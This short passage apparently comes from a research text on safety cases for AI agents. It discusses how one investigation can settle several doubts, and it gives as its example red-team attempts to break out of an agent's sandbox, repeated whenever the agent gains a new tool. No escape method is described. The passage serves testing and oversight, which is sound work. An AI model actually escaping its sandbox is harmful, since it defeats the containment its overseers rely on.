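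Both scores treat the doubts as separate, although Barrett and colleagues note that one investigation may help settle several. A serious attempt to break out of the agent's sandbox tests the premise that the sandbox is sealed, and may also reveal a route to harm that nobody had listed. If the team repeats the attempt whenever the agent gets a new tool, the team will also detect some of the changes that take the agent outside the safety case's scope.
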